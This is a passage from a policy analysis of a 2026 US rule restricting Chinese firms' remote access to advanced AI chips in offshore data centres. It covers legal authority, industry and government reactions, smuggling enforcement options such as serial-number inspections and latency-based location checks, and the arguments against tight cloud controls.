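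In May, BIS had also given operators some reassurance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that, "until further notice", the agency's guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. It is unclear how much of that assurance still applies.

New leases face stricter rules. An operator that starts supplying a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived needs a licence for the change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

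It is less clear whether the rule covers data centres inside the United States. BIS describes the restriction in its summary as covering overseas data centres, but elsewhere in the rule it refers to data centres "wherever located". The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys chips at home and installs them in Virginia does none of these, so a Chinese company could probably still rent them, though it might not want its model weights on a server that the American authorities could easily access.

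How many leases survive will depend mostly on how BIS handles applications. It has promised to consider them case by case, which doesn't indicate how many it will approve. ByteDance and Tencent may keep their clusters if BIS approves most applications with conditions, but offshore frontier training will become very difficult in 2027 if it refuses most of them.

### The dispute over authority

Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. Its lawyers have mostly worked around that position by regulating how chips are shipped and used instead of customers' access to them. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the old exception but does not abolish it.

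The Remote Access Security Act would address remote access more directly by letting BIS require a licence for it. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by the time BIS issued its own rule. The bill would still add to that rule, because it could cover a chip that never left the United States, or one that arrived abroad years ago and has served the same Chinese customer ever since.

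Opponents of the rule can also cite the House vote, arguing that Congress would have no need to grant BIS the power to control rentals if BIS already had it. Supporters can reply that the export statute has long let BIS restrict what buyers do with American goods abroad, and that Congress often passes laws to settle a doubtful point. BIS's authority seems fairly strong over new shipments but weaker over chips already in place.

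The rule's drafting was also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". That may be better evidence of rivalry in Washington than of whether the rule is legal. Companies may wait a long time for a court to decide its legality, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law for challenging agency decisions.

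### The first three weeks

Suppliers reacted well before the February deadline. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale, which made nearly three quarters of its 2025 sales to ByteDance, would have failed that requirement. After the rule came out, Nvidia's sellers reportedly told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). This is stricter than the rule, which allows small rentals.

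The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is nearly twice the value of Tencent's lease from Oracle. However, the total includes delayed deals, which may go ahead once BIS grants a licence.

Most of the visible damage is to future capacity. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned investors the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half the capacity Southeast Asian operators had signed deals for might never materialise. Some operators had reserved electricity for Chinese customers well in advance to lock in the price.

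By early December, no public report showed that an operator had shut off a running cluster rented by a Chinese company. The closest case is Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor. The US blacklisted it on 24 November, along with Megaspeed and five related companies. It is unclear whether Alibaba can still use the chips.

Malaysia has cooperated, though it seems poorly equipped to enforce the controls. On 12 November it was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A week later it was asking Washington to clarify the rule before notifying its 117 approved data-centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026). By 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking the US for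 the names of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia lacked proper records of them. He also asked how the Americans expected Malaysia to enforce the rule (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

Malaysia has also limited its cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on Chinese investors. His examples concerned chips made in Malaysia, not chips installed there, so it's unclear what he would accept for data centres. If Malaysia refuses, it could face the import restrictions and tighter chip controls that BIS has threatened to impose on countries that tolerate evasion.

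Singapore's visible response has been to continue investigating Megaspeed alongside the American authorities. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted.

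### Catching smuggled chips

The new licence requirement for the five countries should make smuggling harder. Until November, a front company in Malaysia could order servers without any American official reviewing the sale. A non-American buyer must now get a licence first. But smugglers can use other countries, such as Vietnam and India, or ship directly from the United States, as Hao Global did.

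Licences help only if someone checks what applicants say, and BIS has few people to do it. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that one American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 55 data centres in operation, according to Tan Ai Leng, so visiting each of them once would take an officer more than a year at one inspection a week. BIS's annual budget was about $191 million at the time, well under half the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants sent to China in a few weeks. Hiring more officers is therefore the simplest of the enforcement proposals, and most of the others depend on it.

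Enforcement also depends on political will, which extra inspectors can't supply. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China.

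**Inspections and serial numbers.** Inspectors would catch more smuggling if they knew which chips should be in a building. Sellers could record the serial number of every chip they supply, and an inspector could pick a small random sample from that list and check that those chips are there. Suppose a company has bought 1,750 eight-chip servers, enough B200s for a low-case frontier run, and has secretly sent a tenth of them to China. If the inspector picks 30 servers from the list at random, the chance that all 30 are still there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

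The inspector has to read the serial numbers from the chips themselves. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used dummy servers to satisfy visitors, which this check should expose. Records are also useful afterwards. Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace machines in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, but the machines had already been in China for some time, and tracing them did not lead to their return.

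**Location checks.** A chip could also show roughly where it is without an on-site inspection. A trusted server sends it an unpredictable message, the chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be close to the server.

Timing a chip's reply to a server in Singapore shows how far away the chip could be. The round trip through optical fibre takes well under a millisecond for a chip in Johor, just across the strait, but at least 45 milliseconds for one in Beijing. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Beijing round trip would take 30 milliseconds. If the reply comes back in 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres from Singapore.

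Engineers have used signal delays to locate ordinary internet machines for more than 20 years. In tests published in 2004, Bamba Gueye and colleagues achieved median errors of under 25 kilometres in western Europe and under 100 in the United States. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, though not to identify a building. Accuracy depends on having trusted servers nearby, and there seems to be little published testing on AI chips in working data centres. In late 2025 Nvidia developed location software of this kind, which its customers can choose to install.

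A slow reply to a location check doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because the network may be congested, and a chip that stops replying may be broken, in storage or in another country. In either case, someone has to inspect the site in person. Location checks also can't cover the hundreds of thousands of H100e already smuggled into China, unless their owners choose to take part. And they don't prevent offshore rental, since a chip that ByteDance rents in Johor would correctly report that it is in Johor.

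The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. According to ABC News, a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips was still before the Senate in mid-November 2026. Nvidia has opposed mandatory hardware controls, arguing that they give hackers weaknesses to exploit and drive away customers. A signed reply to a timing message is much less intrusive than a remote off switch, but foreign buyers may not believe that a chip with the first lacks the second. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip.

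**Rewards for informants.** A separate Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Rewards suit smuggling cases quite well because a large scheme needs many helpers, such as the workers who allegedly repacked Supermicro's servers in unmarked boxes. They would work best against firms with assets, since a front company without any can't pay the fine that funds the reward.

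### If one route closes

Closing the rental market increases the reward for smuggling, as Tang and Tran predicted. A company that loses its lease still needs chips, and will pay a broker more than it would have when it could rent Blackwells legally. Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100e abroad. To replace half of that in a year, smugglers would have to bring in about 500,000 H100e (a little more than Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025) on top of what they would have smuggled anyway.

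The 2026 US rule and tighter enforcement probably can't close these routes quickly, because the new licences apply to the same countries that most of the known smugglers used. The more likely result is partial substitution, with higher prices, more smuggled Blackwells, and a net loss of computing power for Chinese developers. Nobody will have data to test this forecast for some time.

Legal sales, by contrast, expand Chinese companies' access to chips. A company with a licence to buy the reported maximum of 75,000 H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with them in 90 days. That is more than twice the low frontier case, and such a company would have little reason to buy smuggled Hoppers. One of BIS's conditions for these sales is that the buyer must screen remote users, so that it can't pass the computing power on to someone the government hasn't approved (Federal Register, 2026).

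For now, Beijing is preventing this substitution by holding up H200 imports. Even if the imports went ahead, less smuggling wouldn't necessarily mean less computing power in China. If 300,000 legal H200s replaced 100,000 smuggled ones, smuggling would fall, but Chinese developers would have three times as many chips. People who want to slow Chinese training would not welcome that change, though those who want to protect the rule of law might.

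### Which route recovers faster

Small-scale smuggling can recover from a crackdown within months, because it needs only a buyer, a few servers and someone willing to sign a false certificate. The largest channels are much harder to replace. The Supermicro scheme allegedly depended on a Supermicro board member, and the suspected Megaspeed scheme depended on a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware. If enforcement removes these channels, smuggling may return as many small shipments, which are useful for inference and experiments but poorly suited to a frontier training run.

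It would be hard to resume renting a large cluster in secret. Epoch AI could follow the construction of Nusajaya in satellite images. The landlord, electricity company, banks and chip supplier all know about a site like that, and any of them can be asked who the customer is. The operator can cut the customer off with a single decision. Finding the same number of chips in eight-chip servers scattered across hundreds of buildings would take hundreds of searches, each of which might turn up nothing.

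Unlike smuggling, which recovers in spite of the authorities, large-scale rental needs government permission to resume. With that permission, though, it can return very quickly, because the buildings, chips and cables stay in place and a licence from BIS would be enough to restart the work.

Being easy to find also matters less inside China, where American officials can't send an inspector or order an operator to switch off its chips. DeepSeek's Blackwells are probably in Inner Mongolia, so officials can only make spare parts and further chips harder to get. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training home and run their inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This would fit the rule's incentives, because inference can run on separate sites below the threshold, while training needs a large cluster, which is now safest in China.

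### The case against tight cloud controls

Critics of tight controls worry that Washington will lose sight of what Chinese developers are doing. A cloud company knows roughly how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and the American government can press the company to end the lease. The government has no such information about a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and no such leverage over it.

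There was little of that visibility in practice before the rule, because cloud companies kept such figures to themselves. Licence applications will now provide some of them, so approving some rentals on condition that the operator reports on them could reveal more than the open market did, but if BIS rejects nearly all applications, the critics will be right.

Retaliation is harder to assess. China showed in 2025 that it can hurt American manufacturers by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals. Trump's comments about Lutnick suggest that fear of a Chinese reaction has delayed enforcement at least once. Retaliation could outweigh the rental rule's benefits even if, as supporters of the controls can argue, a country that gives in to every threat will have no controls left.

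The last objection is that Chinese customers will turn to Chinese suppliers, and they have begun to do so. Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. They would probably have moved some of that money anyway, since Beijing was already pushing domestic chips and ByteDance had begun to shift its spending by May.

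In the short term, more spending won't get Chinese developers chips that Chinese factories can't make, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's hardware shows how much work remains. In the longer term, the rule could help Huawei improve. Its main weaknesses in that attempt were unstable hardware, slow links and poor software, and demanding customers who can't go elsewhere would help it find and fix these faults. The controls could set back Chinese developers' frontier training by a year or two and still leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor in the 2030s.
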